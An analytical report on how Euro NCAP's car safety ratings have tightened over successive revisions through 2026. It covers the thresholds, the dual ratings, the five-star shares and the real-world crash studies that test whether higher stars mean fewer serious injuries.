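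A new test makes the old ones count for less, even if they stay the same. Sometimes Euro NCAP increases the total number of points. Safety assist went from 13 points in 2019 to 16 in 2020, and in the 2020 plan it was due to reach 18 in 2023. In other cases Euro NCAP keeps the total and takes points away from older tests. The adult area had 38 points before and after the 2020 revision. To make room for far-side protection, information for rescuers and a larger share for whiplash, Euro NCAP cut the side barrier and pole tests from eight points each to six and moved low-speed automatic braking, worth four points, to safety assist.

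Under a prerequisite, a car can earn points in one test only if it reaches a minimum score in another. One example is the minimum score in the pedestrian impact tests, which Euro NCAP lowered in 2020. Also from 2020, a car could earn points for braking automatically in rear-end collisions at city speeds, which often cause whiplash, only if its front seats had scored at least 75% in the whiplash assessment. Such a rule can turn a small weakness into a large loss of points, because a car that narrowly misses the minimum in one test gets nothing for the other.

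Penalties instead take away points a car has already earned. The full compatibility penalty removes half the points in the moving-barrier test. From 2023 that test supplied eight of the adult area's 40 points, so the full penalty lowered the area score by ten percentage points. Autocar Professional's *Car manufacturers have Euro NCAP's Vision 2030 safety parameters in mind* reports that the DS 9, a large family car, got four stars partly because of a compatibility penalty, given for being aggressive towards other vehicles. In 2020 Euro NCAP also introduced a deduction of up to two points for cars without proper information for rescuers.

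An even stricter rule caps the star rating. Euro NCAP colours each part of a dummy's body according to the result, with red the worst, and a car with a red body region can get no more than four stars, however many points it has. The 2020 rules applied this cap to full-scale crash tests. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2021) extended it to the head and leg tests for pedestrians and cyclists, starting in 2023. In any points system, good results in many tests can hide a life-threatening one, and the cap guards against this.

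### Standard equipment and dual ratings

Since 2016, Euro NCAP's basic rating has counted only safety equipment that is standard on the tested variant. A car earns no points in this rating for automatic braking sold as an extra. A new braking test is therefore harder for a cheap model than for an expensive one, because the manufacturer has to fit the system to every car instead of only to those whose buyers pay for it.

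The dual rating softens this rule by giving the car a second result when fitted with its optional safety pack. The pack may contain crash avoidance systems, such as braking for cyclists, lane support and driver monitoring, but a manufacturer cannot use it to improve the rating of a weak body structure. Euro NCAP announces in advance which technologies a pack can include each year.

Auto Express points out that manufacturers only have to confirm that they expect the pack to reach the 25% sales minimum. A second five-star rating may therefore apply to a minority of the cars on the road. It is still useful to buyers who check which version they are buying.

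In its plan for the 2026 scheme, Euro NCAP (2023) decided not to actively extend the dual rating policy for the time being. It considered the policy less relevant now that manufacturers have longer to prepare for each revision. However, the current protocol still refers to optional ratings with agreed installation rates.

### How Euro NCAP chooses the thresholds

Before introducing the overall rating, Euro NCAP calculated how existing cars would score under it. Van Ratingen describes the calculation, which covered 127 cars with four or five stars for adult protection in test results published since 2005. Some of the data did not exist yet, so Euro NCAP estimated the whiplash results and assumed how many cars had stability control. Of the 60 five-star cars, 18 would have kept five stars under the 2009 thresholds, four under the 2010 thresholds and none under the 2012 thresholds.

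So Euro NCAP set the final thresholds beyond what any of these cars could reach and gave manufacturers three years to meet them, an approach it called a "soft landing". Van Ratingen feared that a more dramatic change would confuse consumers and discourage manufacturers from having their cars rated under the new system. Euro NCAP had also considered applying the 2012 thresholds at once and publishing the old ratings alongside the new for a while, but did not pursue this.

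Euro NCAP designed some thresholds to make a particular technology necessary. In 2009 safety assist had seven points: three for seat belt reminders, three for stability control and one for a speed limiter. A car with everything except stability control could get four of the seven, or 57%, which was below the 60% needed for five stars.

Euro NCAP was less precise about automatic emergency braking (AEB). In 2018 it said that careful thresholds would limit four and five stars to well-equipped cars with AEB. Under the 2020 rules, a car with no automatic braking for other cars could still get ten of the sixteen safety assist points, or 62%, which was enough for four stars but not five. To get four stars, such a car would have needed near-perfect results in the rest of the safety assist area, so the claim was probably true in practice, though the rules did not guarantee it.

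The later method of using recent test results and projections worked less well for 2026. The Ratings Group had to choose the thresholds when only a few cars had gone through the 2023 tests, so it made several assumptions and warned that the numbers might need minor corrections. But the five-star thresholds that the Board approved in December 2023 are the same as those in the July 2026 protocol, so manufacturers had two years' notice of these figures.

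Euro NCAP wants five stars to be difficult but within reach. In 2018 van Ratingen was pleased that five stars were still achievable despite the stricter requirements (George Herald, 2018). In 2023 Euro NCAP wrote that achieving its roadmap depended on the industry's engagement, and therefore on stable, feasible requirements.

Euro NCAP has a good practical reason to calibrate the thresholds to recent cars, since manufacturers could ignore a voluntary rating that none of their cars could do well in. But doing so makes five stars a relative standard, because slow progress across the whole industry leads to lower thresholds than fast progress would. The cap for red body regions is less affected because it depends on the injury risk measured in the test.

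### A worked example with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists

Thresholds and new tests interact in the pedestrian and cyclist area. In 2022 this area had 54 points: 36 for impact tests with dummy heads and legs, nine for avoiding pedestrians and nine for avoiding cyclists. For 2023 Euro NCAP planned to raise the total to 63 by adding nine points for motorcycles: six for automatic braking and three for systems that keep a car from leaving its lane when a motorcycle is overtaking or coming the other way. *Euro NCAP Safety Ratings*, a table of the 2023 results, confirms the total of 63.

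Suppose a car earns 75% of the first 54 points, or 40.5, and none of the nine added in 2023. Its score falls eleven percentage points, from 75% in 2022 to 64% in 2023, although it protects people exactly as well as before. The 2023 figure is 40.5 divided by 63, or 64.3%, which Euro NCAP rounds down.

The five-star threshold for this area rose from 60% in 2022 to 70% in 2023, so the car falls from five stars to four. Neither change alone would have lowered its rating, because a score of 64% would have met the old threshold and 75% would have met the new one.

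The five-star threshold rose from 32.4 points in 2022 to 44.1 in 2023, an increase of 11.7 points, although the new motorcycle tests were worth only nine. A car that had just managed five stars in 2022 would have needed full marks in every motorcycle test and another 2.7 points from the older tests to keep them in 2023. The actual effect of the revision was harder to predict, because Euro NCAP also changed the head and leg tests.

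Euro NCAP could have cancelled the effect of the motorcycle tests by lowering the threshold to 51%. The 32.4 points needed in 2022 are 51.4% of the 63 points available with those tests, so any car that had five stars in this area in 2022 could have kept them without detecting any motorcycles.

Something similar, though less extreme, happened in 2020. The area grew from 48 points to 54 to cover additional pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. In June 2018 Euro NCAP planned to raise the five-star threshold from 60% to 70% at the same time to reflect the added content, but it later decided to keep the threshold at 60% until the next revision.

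| Rating years | Points in the area | Five-star threshold | Points needed | Share of the older points needed without any new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 48 | 60% | 28.8 | – |
| 2020, as planned in June 2018 | 54 | 70% | 37.8 | 79% |
| 2020–2022, as adopted | 54 | 60% | 32.4 | 68% |
| 2023–2024 | 63 | 70% | 44.1 | 82% |

A car with 75% of the 48 older points and none of the six new ones would have scored 66% in 2020. It would have dropped to four stars under the original plan, but would have kept five under the threshold Euro NCAP adopted. Euro NCAP introduced the new tests on time, but a manufacturer with such a car could ignore them for another three years and keep its five stars.

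The safety assist threshold for five stars fell from 60% in 2012 to 50% in 2016. Euro NCAP had added lane support and automatic braking to the area in between, so 50% in 2016 could be harder to reach than 60% in 2012. Judging whether a revision made the rating stricter therefore requires looking at the tests and the thresholds together.

### The 2026 scheme

In 2026, four stages of safety worth 100 points each replaced the old assessment areas. The table's figures are from Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026).

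| Stage | Points available | Five stars in 2026 | Five stars in 2027 | Five stars from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | Monitoring occupants 30, driver engagement 30, vehicle assistance 40 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Crash avoidance | Frontal collisions 60, lane departure 20, low-speed collisions 20 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Crash protection | Frontal impact 40, side impact 35, rear impact 5, pedestrians and cyclists 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
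| Post-crash safety | Rescue information 40, intervention after a crash 25, getting people out 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

From 2028, the threshold falls by ten percentage points with each lower star level, down to 40% for one star. A car's weakest stage still determines its star rating. Euro NCAP gives crash protection half the weight when choosing the best cars of the year, but these weights don't affect the stars.

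The new structure gives some subjects much more weight. Driver monitoring was worth one of sixteen safety assist points in 2020 and is now worth 25 of the 100 points for safe driving. To get the highest scores, a car has to track the driver's eyes and head continuously and adjust its assistance systems to the driver's state. Euro NCAP also rewards systems that recognise the effects of alcohol or drugs, and cars that stop safely if the driver stops responding.

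Information for rescuers has gained even more weight. Rescue sheets, which help firefighters cut people out of a car safely, account for 35 of the 100 post-crash points. A car that earns none of these points can score at most 65% in that stage, which limits it to three stars. In 2020, the equivalent failure reduced a car's score by at most two points in an area worth 38. The sheets are among the cheapest things for a manufacturer to improve, since they don't require any change to the car.

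Euro NCAP makes one exception to the rule about the weakest stage. Up to five surplus points can move between neighbouring stages among the first three. A car with 57% for safe driving in 2026 is three points short of five stars, but it can make up the difference with at least 73% for crash avoidance. Safe driving and crash protection are not neighbours, so a strong body structure cannot make up for poor driver monitoring. Euro NCAP introduced this exception mainly to make the rating more stable, so that a car is less likely to lose a whole star over a tiny difference in one stage.

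Assisted driving systems steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. If a car's system does too little to keep the driver attentive, the car now loses all 30 points for driver engagement, even if the system is an optional extra. This limits its safe driving score to 70%, which could still be enough for five stars in 2026 and 2027, but not from 2028, even with five points from crash avoidance.

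Euro NCAP has also reserved the right to withhold a star rating if drivers would find a car's warnings or interventions unacceptable. It intends to do this only in extraordinary cases and would contact the manufacturer first. It would base this decision partly on false alarms during road tests and the test driver's opinion, so manufacturers cannot calculate this risk in advance as they can with points.

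Manufacturers have a new reason to aim above the current thresholds. If a car already meets the next year's requirements for the same number of stars, and the tests have not changed, Euro NCAP automatically updates its rating to the new year, which extends the rating's validity by a year. A five-star car that barely reaches 60% for safe driving in 2026 will not benefit, since five stars require 70% in 2027.

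### What the new scheme leaves out

The 2026 revision removed two of the old assessment areas but kept most of their tests. Euro NCAP wanted to avoid changing the star ratings of future models too radically, so it first moved the existing tests into the new stages and recalculated their points, then added new content.

Child protection no longer has a separate threshold. Until 2025 a car with excellent adult protection could not get five stars if it protected children poorly. Now the results for child dummies count towards the frontal and side impact scores. Euro NCAP still checks how well a car accommodates child seats, and deducts any shortfall from the crash protection score. This keeps some pressure on manufacturers, but they can make up a modest deduction more easily than a failed threshold.

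The former pedestrian and cyclist area is now split between crash avoidance and crash protection. A car that gets ten of the 20 points for pedestrian and cyclist impacts can still reach 80% in crash protection by earning 70 of the other 80 points, all of which can come from protecting its own occupants. The 2009 scheme had ruled out this kind of offsetting. Euro NCAP now limits it by giving a car with fewer than ten impact points no credit for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Such a car loses 20 of its 100 crash avoidance points, so it needs a perfect result in the rest of that stage to reach 80%.

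The clearest example of "scrap and build" so far came in 2020, when Euro NCAP dropped the frontal test in which part of the car's front hit a fixed barrier and introduced one with a moving barrier. It kept the test in which the car hits a barrier across its full width. Euro NCAP also stopped awarding points for stability control, which supplied three of the seven safety assist points in 2009 and none of the thirteen in 2018. In the 2026 scheme, Euro NCAP still tests seat belt reminders, but a car no longer needs adequate front seat belt reminders to score for driver monitoring.

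## How many cars still reached five stars after each revision

A safety test can stay ahead of manufacturers in two senses. It can still give good and bad cars of the same year different results, and a better score can still mean a safer car. Either can be true without the other. If every manufacturer built an excellent car, for instance, a good test would give them all the same top mark. Star counts show only whether the rating still tells cars apart. Finding out whether a better score means a safer car requires data from real accidents.

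### Five-star results by year

If a revision makes five stars harder to earn, the share of cars earning them should fall at first, then recover as manufacturers catch up. The table below lets us check this for the schemes that began in 2020, 2023 and 2026. It counts new models and excludes variants of cars that Euro NCAP had already rated.

The figures for 2019 come from Euro NCAP's *The Year in Numbers* (2020), for 2021 from *The year in numbers 2021* (2022), for 2022 from *Year in Numbers 2022*, and for 2023 to 2025 from *InReview 2025*. The 2020 figures are calculated from Euro NCAP's count of 109 new models from 2020 to 2022, with an average five-star share of 74%. Subtracting the 2021 and 2022 models leaves 11 for 2020, about nine of them with five stars. The 2026 row is the total of the July, September and November rounds.

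| Year | New models | Five stars | Four stars | Three or fewer | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55 | about 41 | – | – | about 75% |
| 2020 (new scheme) | 11 | about 9 | – | – | about 80% |
| 2021 | 33 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 67% |
| 2022 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 0 | 77% |
| 2023 (new scheme) | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 82% |
| 2024 | 41 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 68% |
| 2025 | 108 | 76 | 30 | 2 | 70% |
| 2026 (new scheme) | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 88% |

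The share of cars earning five stars rose in 2023 and again in 2026, the first years of revisions that tightened the requirements, even though a fall was expected. It was lowest in 2021 and 2024, each the second year of a scheme.

One reason is that few cars are tested in a new scheme's first year, so a single car can move the five-star share by six percentage points or more. Another is that carmakers rush to have cars rated before the rules tighten. Euro NCAP attributed the record number of tests in 2025 partly to the announcement of tighter protocols for 2026, along with new brands and more electric and hybrid cars. In 2022 it noted that the latest models scored very well after "taking advantage of the additional year" before the new tests. The cars tested in a scheme's first year are then those whose makers were ready for it.

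Whole rating periods are a better guide because they include both the cars tested early and the rush of cars tested near the end. Euro NCAP reports that an average of 78% of cars earned five stars in the years immediately before 2020, and 74% from 2020 to 2022. From 2023 to 2025, 118 of 166 cars did, or 71%. The share therefore fell by four percentage points after the 2020 revision and three after the 2023 revision. These drops are small, given that many cars would have lost a star under the new requirements if they had not been changed.

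The tightening between 2009 and 2012 was more severe. Van Ratingen calculated in 2008 that none of 60 existing five-star cars would keep that rating under the 2012 thresholds. Yet by 2016, cars with a valid five-star rating made up 74% of sales in the European Union (Williams, 2017, *Euro NCAP Roadmap 2025*). Some of those cars probably still had ratings from 2010 or 2011, so the figure does not show exactly how quickly manufacturers recovered.

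### Shares of models and shares of sales

The yearly table gives a luxury car that few people buy the same weight as a best-seller. Euro NCAP has also published sales by star level for certain years. The figures below are shares of the cars sold with a valid rating. The 2016 figures were originally shares of all cars sold, so they are recalculated here to match.

| Year of sale | Cars sold with a valid rating | Five stars | Four stars | Three or fewer |
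|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 93% | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 2021 | 93% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 2022 | 90% | 71% | 17% | 12% |

No new model scored below four stars in 2022, but 12% of the rated cars sold that year had three stars or fewer. Buyers could still choose cars rated in earlier years, including the poor performers of 2021. All the cars with two stars or fewer in 2021 came from Renault and its low-cost brand Dacia. Low-cost brands can sell many cars. Euro NCAP's *Year in Numbers 2024* lists the Dacia Sandero as the most popular car in Europe that year, with about 200,000 sold.

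The star rating therefore distinguished between cars in showrooms somewhat better than the 2022 test results suggest, and better than in 2016. The comparison with 2016 is rough, because the figures for that year include the United Kingdom and the later ones cover only the first three quarters of each year. A five-star rating also counts the same in the sales figures whether a car earned it last month or five years earlier.

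### Expired ratings and retested cars

Ratings expire after six years, which deals with part of this problem. But Euro NCAP does not lower a car's stars when its rating expires, and the manufacturer can keep selling the car.

The share of cars sold with an expired rating has grown. In 2019, 92% of cars sold had a valid rating and 3% had never been rated, so about 5% must have had an expired rating. By the third quarter of 2025, the expired share had reached 16%. Van Ratingen reports that three out of four cars rated in the last six years received five stars, but this figure excludes cars with expired ratings. Buyers can tell from an expired rating that the result is old, but expiry can also make the overall results look better than they are, because the oldest designs drop out of the statistics while they are still on sale.

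Retests give some idea of how old designs would do under current rules. The requirements had tightened enough that several cars still on sale got zero stars, among them the Fiat Punto in 2017, the Fiat Panda in 2018 and the Renault Zoe in 2021. The Zoe, an updated version of an existing model, scored 14% for safety assist, when even one star had required 30% in 2018. The best cars of 2021, the Subaru Outback and the Nissan Qashqai, scored 95% in the same area.

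A car's weakest area decides its stars, so a car with zero stars can still offer some protection in a crash. A fall to zero stars also does not show that a car has become less safe since its first test, because the tests have changed too. Checking this for a facelifted car like the Zoe would require comparing its injury readings in tests that stayed the same.

Other cars did well when retested. Škoda (2025) announced that the Enyaq and Octavia had kept their five stars under that year's criteria. In 2024, Euro NCAP graded the BYD Atto 3's assisted driving, which is rated separately from the stars, "Not Recommended". BYD then changed the hardware and updated the software over the internet, and the grade rose to "Good" in 2025.

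Škoda was reporting its own success, and a manufacturer that expects zero stars has no reason to ask for another test. The known retests therefore cannot show how a typical ageing car would score. Euro NCAP could find out by retesting a random sample of cars with expired ratings.

### The first results under the 2026 scheme

The first two cars, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both earned five stars in July 2026. Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) presents them as evidence that European and Chinese manufacturers had adapted to the harder tests. Three of the four cars in the September round earned five stars (Euro NCAP, 2026), as did nine of the ten in November. Virgilio's *Euro NCAP, pioggia di 5 stelle per la sicurezza* (2026) lists the November scores. The count of 16 leaves out a few results published in these months that rested wholly or mainly on 2025 tests, such as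 those for the Kia K4 and the Denza BAO 5.

The scores can also show whether cars cluster just above the thresholds, as one might expect if manufacturers aim for five stars and no more. The table covers the 14 five-star cars.

| Stage | Threshold in 2026 | Range of scores | Cars no more than four points above it | Cars that reach the 2028 threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 60% | 62–79% | 3 | 0 |
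| Crash avoidance | 70% | 71–89% | 4 | 5 |
| Crash protection | 80% | 84–94% | 1 | 14 |
| Post-crash safety | 80% | 88–95% | 0 | 14 |

Half of the five-star cars scored within four points of the five-star threshold in at least one stage. The Kia Seltos, for example, scored 71% for crash avoidance, where it needed 70%. Other cars were well above the thresholds, and the scores do not bunch tightly at any of them. A proper check for bunching would also look for a gap just below each threshold, but that is impossible here because only two cars missed five stars. All 16 cars, including the two with four stars overall, passed the five-star threshold for post-crash safety, so that stage did not affect which cars got five stars.

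One of those two was the Cupra Raval, which was two points short for safe driving and four short for crash avoidance. An optional safety pack raised these scores by 14 and 11 points, and the car received a second rating, of five stars, with the pack fitted. Euro NCAP would have preferred the equipment to be standard, but accepted that making it optional keeps the basic car affordable.

The Nissan Leaf missed the five-star threshold in three stages, and was furthest behind in crash avoidance, where it scored 58%. ecomento.de's *Elektro-SUV Škoda Peaq erzielt Bestwert 2026 beim Unfallschutz* (2026) gives two of the reasons it fell short: the Leaf has no standard radar at its front corners, and its centre airbag, which stops the front occupants from hitting each other, is optional.

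The temporary thresholds explain much of the high five-star share. Gemelli (2026) makes this connection in *Nuovi test Euro NCAP 2026*, and Autotouring (2026) points out that the BMW iX3 would have missed five stars under the limits that apply from 2028. If neither the cars nor the tests changed, 13 of the 14 five-star cars would lose at least one star in 2028. The exception is the Zeekr 7GT, which scored 79% for safe driving and could make up the missing point from its surplus in crash avoidance. Even after borrowing the maximum of five points, the Mercedes-Benz GLE would have only 79%.

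The effect of the 2027 requirements is less severe. Virgilio calls the GLE the first car of the year to meet the stricter five-star requirements for 2027. By the published thresholds alone, however, the iX3 and the 7GT had already met them in July, and the BMW X5 met them in the same round as the GLE.

### Saturation or a target met

A five-star share of about 70% could mean that the rating has become saturated, or that manufacturers built the cars Euro NCAP asked for, as the roadmaps intended.

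The stars now separate cars rated in the same year rather poorly. Two cars picked at random from those rated in 2025 have a 43% chance of having different numbers of stars. For the 2026 cars, the chance is 23%. It would be over 80% if equal numbers of cars had each result from zero to five stars. In November 2025, when 18 of 23 cars earned five stars, Euro NCAP (2025) acknowledged that many vehicles now earn five stars and told buyers to look at the percentages to find the best ones.

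The percentages do contain more information. Several five-star cars of 2026 have weaknesses that the stars hide:

- The Škoda Peaq has the highest crash protection score so far but no system to detect a child left in the car.
- The Geely E2 did not protect the driver's legs adequately in a simulated frontal crash.
- The Zeekr 7GT scored poorly for its controls because so many of them are on a touchscreen.

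So the tests behind the star rating are not saturated. Euro NCAP could separate these cars again by raising thresholds, without inventing a new test, and it will raise them in 2027 and 2028.

There is also good evidence that manufacturers changed their cars. Euro NCAP began to promote automatic braking for cyclists in 2018, and by 2019 about 80% of the cars it tested had cyclist detection as standard. Centre airbags were standard on 19 of 33 new models in 2021 and on 47 of 65 in 2022, soon after the far-side test began to reward them. Most manufacturers chose a simple solution where the rules accepted one. In 2022, 94% of new models could detect a drowsy driver, but only nine cars tracked the driver's eyes, alone or with other methods. Most of the others relied on steering movements or the car's position in its lane.

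This pattern is more consistent with manufacturers improving their cars to meet a target than with a test that no longer required improvement. Euro NCAP may not have caused all the changes, because manufacturers were also preparing for new European safety rules that took effect in July 2022. A steady five-star share also partly reflects Euro NCAP's practice of setting thresholds that it expects manufacturers to be able to reach.

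To establish why cars still reached five stars after a revision, Euro NCAP would need to put cars from before and after it through the same tests. Much better results for the newer cars would show that manufacturers had improved them, while equally good results for both groups would show that the revision had required little that was new. Researchers would also need every car's score in every area, including scores just below a threshold, and a record of who chose each car and who paid for its test.

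Without that record, nobody can calculate exactly how far the choice of cars distorts the series, but few cars sold are models that Euro NCAP has never tested. Manufacturers influence the results more by choosing when a car is tested. If five of the cars that earned five stars in 2022 had instead been tested in 2023 and earned four, the five-star share for 2023 would have been 64% instead of 82%, while the share for 2022 would have fallen only from 77% to 75%. The share for 2023 to 2025 as a whole would have fallen from 71% to 69%.

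## Whether the tightening made cars safer on the road

Most studies comparing Euro NCAP's ratings with real accident records have found that drivers of highly rated cars suffer fewer serious injuries than drivers of poorly rated ones, which suggests that the ratings track safety. It is harder to establish that the tightening caused the improvement, and there is far less evidence on whether announcing the changes years ahead helped.

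### Comparing the two cars in a crash

Comparing injury counts across star levels would be misleading, because some cars attract faster drivers or are driven more on dangerous roads. Researchers often avoid this problem by studying crashes between two cars. The road, the weather and the closing speed are the same for both cars, so they cannot explain why one driver was hurt more badly than the other.

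Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used this method, called paired comparison. They sorted crashes into those that injured both drivers, those that injured only the driver of the model under study, and those that injured only the other driver. Crashes without injuries are not counted. The relative risk is the number of injured drivers in the model divided by the number of injured drivers in the cars it collided with.

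Suppose a car model was in 60 such crashes. Both drivers were injured in 10, only the model's driver in 20, and only the other driver in 30. That makes 30 injured drivers in the model and 40 in the other cars, so the model's relative risk is 30/40, or 0.75. If a second model has a relative risk of 1.0 against similar opponents, drivers of the first have a 25% lower risk of injury in a comparable crash.

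The calculation also has to allow for mass. In a collision, a heavy car changes speed less than a light one, which protects its own driver and raises the other driver's risk of injury. Both effects improve the heavier model's ratio. Lie and Tingvall estimated from 15,901 crashes that every 100 kg changes the risk of injury by 7%.

If the model in the example is 100 kg heavier than the cars it hit, multiplying 0.75 by 1.07 accounts for the extra harm to the other drivers and gives 0.80. Multiplying by 1.07 again removes the protection that the extra weight gives the model's own driver, which brings the figure to 0.86. This is the best figure to compare with a fixed-barrier crash test, which imitates a collision with a car of the same mass.

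### Stars and serious injuries

Lie and Tingvall applied the method to Swedish police reports from January 1994 to March 2000, when no car had yet earned more than four stars. The table gives the relative risk of a severe or fatal injury to the driver.

| Cars | Crashes with a severe or fatal injury | Relative risk, uncorrected | Relative risk, fully corrected for mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 1,227 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
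| Two stars | 226 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 267 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four stars | 59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

They concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. After full correction for mass, the risk in four-star cars was 29% lower than in unrated cars but only 21% lower than in two-star cars. Much of the three-star cars' advantage came from their weight, which averaged 1,450 kg, compared with 1,260 kg for two-star cars.

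The figure for four-star cars is based on 59 crashes. If four of the crashes that injured only the other driver had injured only the four-star car's driver instead, the uncorrected ratio would have been 0.80, not 0.65. The published standard deviation of 0.03 therefore looks too small.

Star ratings made no clear difference to minor injuries. This worried Lie and Tingvall because these included neck injuries that can cause lasting harm, and they asked Euro NCAP to pay more attention to them. Whiplash became part of the adult score in 2009. By 2017, Euro NCAP had compared its whiplash ratings with real-world results and concluded that it could simplify the tests, using fewer crash pulses and injury criteria, without making them much less effective.

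The Swedish insurer Folksam rates car models on their record in real crashes, so researchers can use its ratings as another check on Euro NCAP's stars. *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings* found that each additional star was associated with a 12% lower risk of severe or fatal injury and a 7% lower risk of death or disability. It found no link between stars and the risk of injury when all severities were counted together.

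German data support the link for serious crashes. Pastor's *Paired-Comparison Study* started with 495 head-on collisions in which both cars had a rating and at least one person died or was severely injured. The data section dates the sample to 1998–2002, although the abstract gives 1998–2004. Only 220 collisions were useful for comparing star levels, because in the others the drivers had equally severe injuries or the cars had the same number of stars.

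Pastor used a model that assigns each star level a strength. The chance that one driver has a better outcome than the other is the strength of that driver's car divided by the combined strength of both cars. After adjustment for mass and the sex of the driver, a four-star car had about 2.5 times the strength of a one-star car, which gives its driver a 71% chance of the better outcome. The published standard error implies a wide plausible range for that ratio, from 1.1 to 5.5. Pastor could distinguish the two lower star levels from the two higher ones, but not three stars from four.

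Mass had the strongest effect. Pastor estimated that the drivers of a 1,500 kg car with four stars and a 2,000 kg car with one star would be about equally safe if they collided head-on. A buyer who compares the stars of a small car and a large one therefore learns little about which would better protect its driver in a collision between the two.

The largest and most recent of these studies is *Developments in car crash safety*, a 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues. It used Swedish police reports of 202,360 two-car crashes and emergency care records of 57,863 occupant injuries to compare cars by star level and by launch period.

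| Outcome | Five-star cars compared with two-star cars | Cars launched in 2015–2018 compared with 1980–1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of injuries that were serious | 34% lower | 67% lower |
| Risk of serious or fatal injury | 22% lower (±4) | 58% lower (±17) |
| Risk of death | 40% lower (±16) | 88% lower (±57) |
| Risk of permanent impairment | 42% lower (±4) | 73% lower (±14) |

An earlier comparison of five-star and two-star cars, based on police and insurance data, put the difference at 23% (±8) for serious and fatal injuries and 68% (±32) for deaths alone. The ranges for deaths in the two comparisons overlap, so they do not show that the advantage of five-star cars has shrunk.

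The comparison by launch period is more useful for judging progress over time, but it starts well before Euro NCAP's first tests in 1997. Kullgren and colleagues found that protection had improved steadily throughout, so it is hard to credit any particular revision of the rating with the progress. In the comparison by stars, five-star cars are probably newer on average, because two-star results were common in the first years of testing. Some of their advantage may therefore come from general progress in car design.

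### A study that found no link

By contrast, Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton (2010), in *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test*, found no statistically significant relationship between Euro NCAP scores and either death or serious injury. They used British accident data from 1996 to 2008, selecting 1,259 cases from crashes that closely resembled Euro NCAP's tests.

They also compared drivers by the colour Euro NCAP gave their car for head protection in a frontal crash. Drivers in cars rated yellow, which is worse than the top colour, had 0.6 times the odds of a serious head injury. The uncertainty ran from 0.2 to 1.7, so the odds in these cars could have been much lower or substantially higher. With such a small sample, they could easily have missed a difference of the size the Swedish researchers reported.

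The result still matters for the tightening because it concerns finer distinctions than two stars versus five. Segui-Gomez and colleagues suggested that Euro NCAP should review the injury limits that separate one colour from the next. Euro NCAP can tighten these limits, but if a car just inside a limit is no safer on the road than one just outside it, tightening that limit will make the test harder without necessarily preventing injuries.

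### Pedestrian scores

In *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes*, Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues compared Euro NCAP's pedestrian scores with the injuries of about 500 pedestrians hit by cars in Sweden between 2003 and 2010. They used hospital diagnoses to estimate each person's risk of permanent impairment. For cars with medium scores, the risk of at least 1% impairment was 17% lower than for cars with low scores. The reduction was larger for more severe impairment, at 26% for at least 5% impairment and 38% for at least 10%.

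These reductions applied in urban areas with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. Strandroth and colleagues found no significant reduction on faster roads, which is plausible because a softer bonnet can absorb only so much energy. They also had too few accidents involving high-scoring cars to study those cars. Their results therefore support Euro NCAP's effort to get manufacturers out of the lowest range, but don't show how much more pedestrians gained when five stars began to require high pedestrian scores.

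### How quickly new equipment spread

A year after automatic emergency braking (AEB) entered the rating in 2014, it was available on more than 70% of the cars Euro NCAP rated, according to Euro NCAP's presentation *the roadmap to 2020* (2016). The presentation also compares the standard equipment of the 2009 and 2016 Toyota Prius. The 2009 car had front, side and knee airbags, and seat belt reminders for every seat. The 2016 car added automatic braking for cars and pedestrians, speed assistance, a lane departure alert with steering control, and better rear seat belts.

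The 70% includes cars for which AEB was an optional extra, and it covers newly rated models, not all cars sold. To judge the announcement's effect, we would also need to know how many models offered AEB before Euro NCAP said it would reward it, and how quickly that number was already growing. Sensors were becoming cheaper, and manufacturers had other reasons to develop them, including future driving automation. The spread of centre airbags soon after the far-side test began to reward them is stronger evidence, because the share of cars with a specific part rose sharply within a year.

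The new equipment took much longer to affect accidents. In Roadmap 2025, Euro NCAP acknowledged that few cars on the road had the latest driver assistance systems, so these systems would not yet have had much effect on which types of crash were common or how often they happened. It saw a clear effect from older equipment, such as stability control and side curtain airbags, on some serious accidents, including single-car rollovers.

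The delay comes from the age of the cars in use. Van Ratingen put their average age in 2025 at 12.5 years. A car of that age was built around 2013, before Euro NCAP tested AEB. Any benefit from the 2020 and 2023 revisions is therefore mostly still to come, and current road deaths cannot show whether those revisions worked.

Until then, estimates of the benefit are partly forecasts. In 2017, Euro NCAP's British laboratory, Thatcham, expected that fitting every new car with AEB that detects pedestrians and cyclists could prevent 2,700 deaths and serious injuries a year in the United Kingdom (*15,000 Killed and Seriously Injured Saved Annually in the UK*). Researchers can test such forecasts by comparing the accident records of cars with and without the system. Euro NCAP's *Publications & guidelines* lists such studies from 2015, on rear-end crashes and British insurance claims. But even an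 exact measurement of what AEB prevents would not show how many manufacturers fitted it because of the rating.

### The estimate of 76,000 lives saved

In September 2017, Euro NCAP (2017) credited its crash tests and evolving protocols with saving an estimated 76,000 lives in the European Union. Seven months earlier, the figure had been 78,000. *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017), a press release from Global NCAP, which supports such programmes worldwide, attributes the higher figure in a footnote to a report by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). That figure was an estimate of the car-occupant deaths Europe had avoided between 1998 and 2015.

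That report, ETSC's *10th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN) Report* (2016), calculates recent savings by assuming that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 2010 level. If 100 people died in the first year, 90 in the second and 80 in the third, this method would count 30 lives saved. It gives 20,580 fewer road deaths from 2011 to 2015. Euro NCAP's figure probably comes from a similar calculation with an earlier starting year.

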